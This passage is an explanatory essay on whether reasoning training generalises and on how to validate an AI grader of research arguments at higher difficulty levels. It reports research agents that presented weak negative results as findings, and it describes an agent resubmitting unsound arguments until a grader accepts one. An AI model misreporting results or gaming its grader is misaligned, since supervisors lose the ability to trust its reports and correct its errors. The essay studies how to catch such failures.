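Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found more transfer, but it depended on the training method. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded right answers, while supervised training had the model imitate a larger model's solutions. They measured transfer by

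transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

On four tests that require little reasoning, the index was +29.3 after reinforcement learning and −41.2 after training to imitate solutions with long reasoning. One test, which involves answering questions in a conversation, accounted for nearly nine tenths of the positive result. Accuracy on it rose from 10% to 28.2%. A model that starts at 10% may have trouble with the format, so part of this gain could come from following instructions better.

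The starting models may also explain why the two studies disagree. Hu and colleagues used a small model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's examples, while Huan and colleagues used a model straight from pretraining, which had more room to improve. In both studies, even the tests in unfamiliar subjects had known answers, so the results measure transfer to new subjects and provide little evidence about questions that nobody can answer.

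In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closer to open-ended work. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. The table also includes General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many prompts. The conversation score is the share of comparisons the model won, as judged by another language model.

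| Training | Mathematics | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects, checked answers (General-Reasoner) | 77.0% | 30.3% |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics greatly improved conversation, as Amodei would expect. But General-Reasoner, trained on far more questions from many more subjects, did no better, which is evidence against the idea that adding verifiable tasks will eventually be enough. These models are very small by current standards, so larger ones may behave differently. Training on chat worked best, but its reward came from a model of what people prefer, and Bowkis and colleagues distrust that kind of signal for hard research questions.

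### Open-ended research

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite as evidence a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-authored. The researchers gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 to run the model. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

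The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had rejected promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

The agents also had AI reviewers assess their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an AI grader, since the models seem to have recognized flaws they couldn't fix. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

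Two papers can't show that the gap is growing. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Because a rejected paper can be close to the standard or far from it, papers can improve steadily and still be rejected.

METR has more direct evidence about judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

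### Using a grader beyond difficulty 5

Suppose a supervisor has an AI grader that accepts or rejects research arguments. An expert needs 2^d hours to check an argument of difficulty level d, which is 32 hours at level 5, 64 hours at level 6, and 1,024 hours, or about half a working year, at level 10. The grader has done well up to level 5, and the supervisor wants to use it at levels 6 and 10.

To test whether a grader is likely to work at level 6, the supervisor can choose one using only answers up to level 4 and score it once at level 5, then do the same one level lower, choosing with answers up to level 3 and scoring at level 4. If accuracy holds both times, it will plausibly hold at level 6. This isn't certain, because some of Faria and Candido Junior's networks were nearly perfect just past their training range and then failed abruptly.

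The supervisor should therefore also check some verdicts at level 6. If experts check 60 random verdicts and find no mistake, the error rate is probably below 5%. Checking that many would take 3,840 hours, or about two years of one expert's time. The supervisor can also insert known flaws into arguments and see whether the grader finds them, which takes less time. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another looks for them. The inserted flaws should include some that become more common at level 6, such as studies that share a doubtful assumption.

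Even a grader whose accuracy holds can become less useful. Suppose it accepts 95% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones, and a share s of all arguments is sound. The share of accepted arguments that are unsound is then

0.10(1 − s) / (0.10(1 − s) + 0.95s)

If half of all arguments are sound, 9.5% of the accepted ones are unsound. If only one in ten is sound, which is more likely on harder questions, the share rises to 49%. An agent that submits ten versions of an unsound argument has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, if the verdicts are independent, so the supervisor should limit resubmissions. The supervisor should also repeat the spot checks if developers start to train agents against the grader.

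The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If 5% of accepted arguments are unsound and a check takes 64 hours, skipping the check makes sense only when an undetected mistake would waste less than 64/0.05 = 1,280 hours of work. Skipping it may be acceptable when choosing the next experiment, but not when deploying an AI system that could do serious harm.

Level 10 is much harder to justify. The supervisor has answers only for levels 1 to 5, so can't rehearse a jump of five levels, and 60 checks would take one expert about 31 years. Testing the grader on inserted flaws is still practical and could show that it fails, but a pass would cover only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought of. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended, some of which could be as hard as level 10. But solved problems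 may be easier to judge than those still open, and an argument can be unsound even if its conclusion is true.

To rely on the grader's bare verdict at level 10, the supervisor would need good results on all these tests and a well-supported reason to think the same skill is enough at every level. There is such a reason for addition, because the rule for carrying never changes. Nobody has one for research arguments, so the supervisor should ask for checkable steps instead of a bare verdict.

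An agent might divide a level-10 argument into 32 parts of level 5, where the grader has a good record. If each verdict is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 32 are right is only 19%. At 99.8% per part, it is 94%. Division therefore works best when the grader is extremely reliable on the parts or when the conclusion would still hold if a few verdicts were wrong. Someone must also judge whether the parts together support the conclusion, which may be the hardest task if the parts share assumptions. A level-6 argument divides into only two level-5 parts, so asking for steps is worthwhile whenever a mistake would be serious.

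Sometimes the supervisor will have neither good evidence about the grader nor an argument that divides into checkable parts. Experts can still use the grader's verdicts to decide what to read first, as long as they also read a random sample. The supervisor can also look for a narrower question at level 6 whose answer would be useful, or act on a small scale where people can notice and reverse a mistake. But there may be no safe small trial for deploying a potentially dangerous AI system, and if the case for deployment depends on the level-10 argument, the supervisor should wait.
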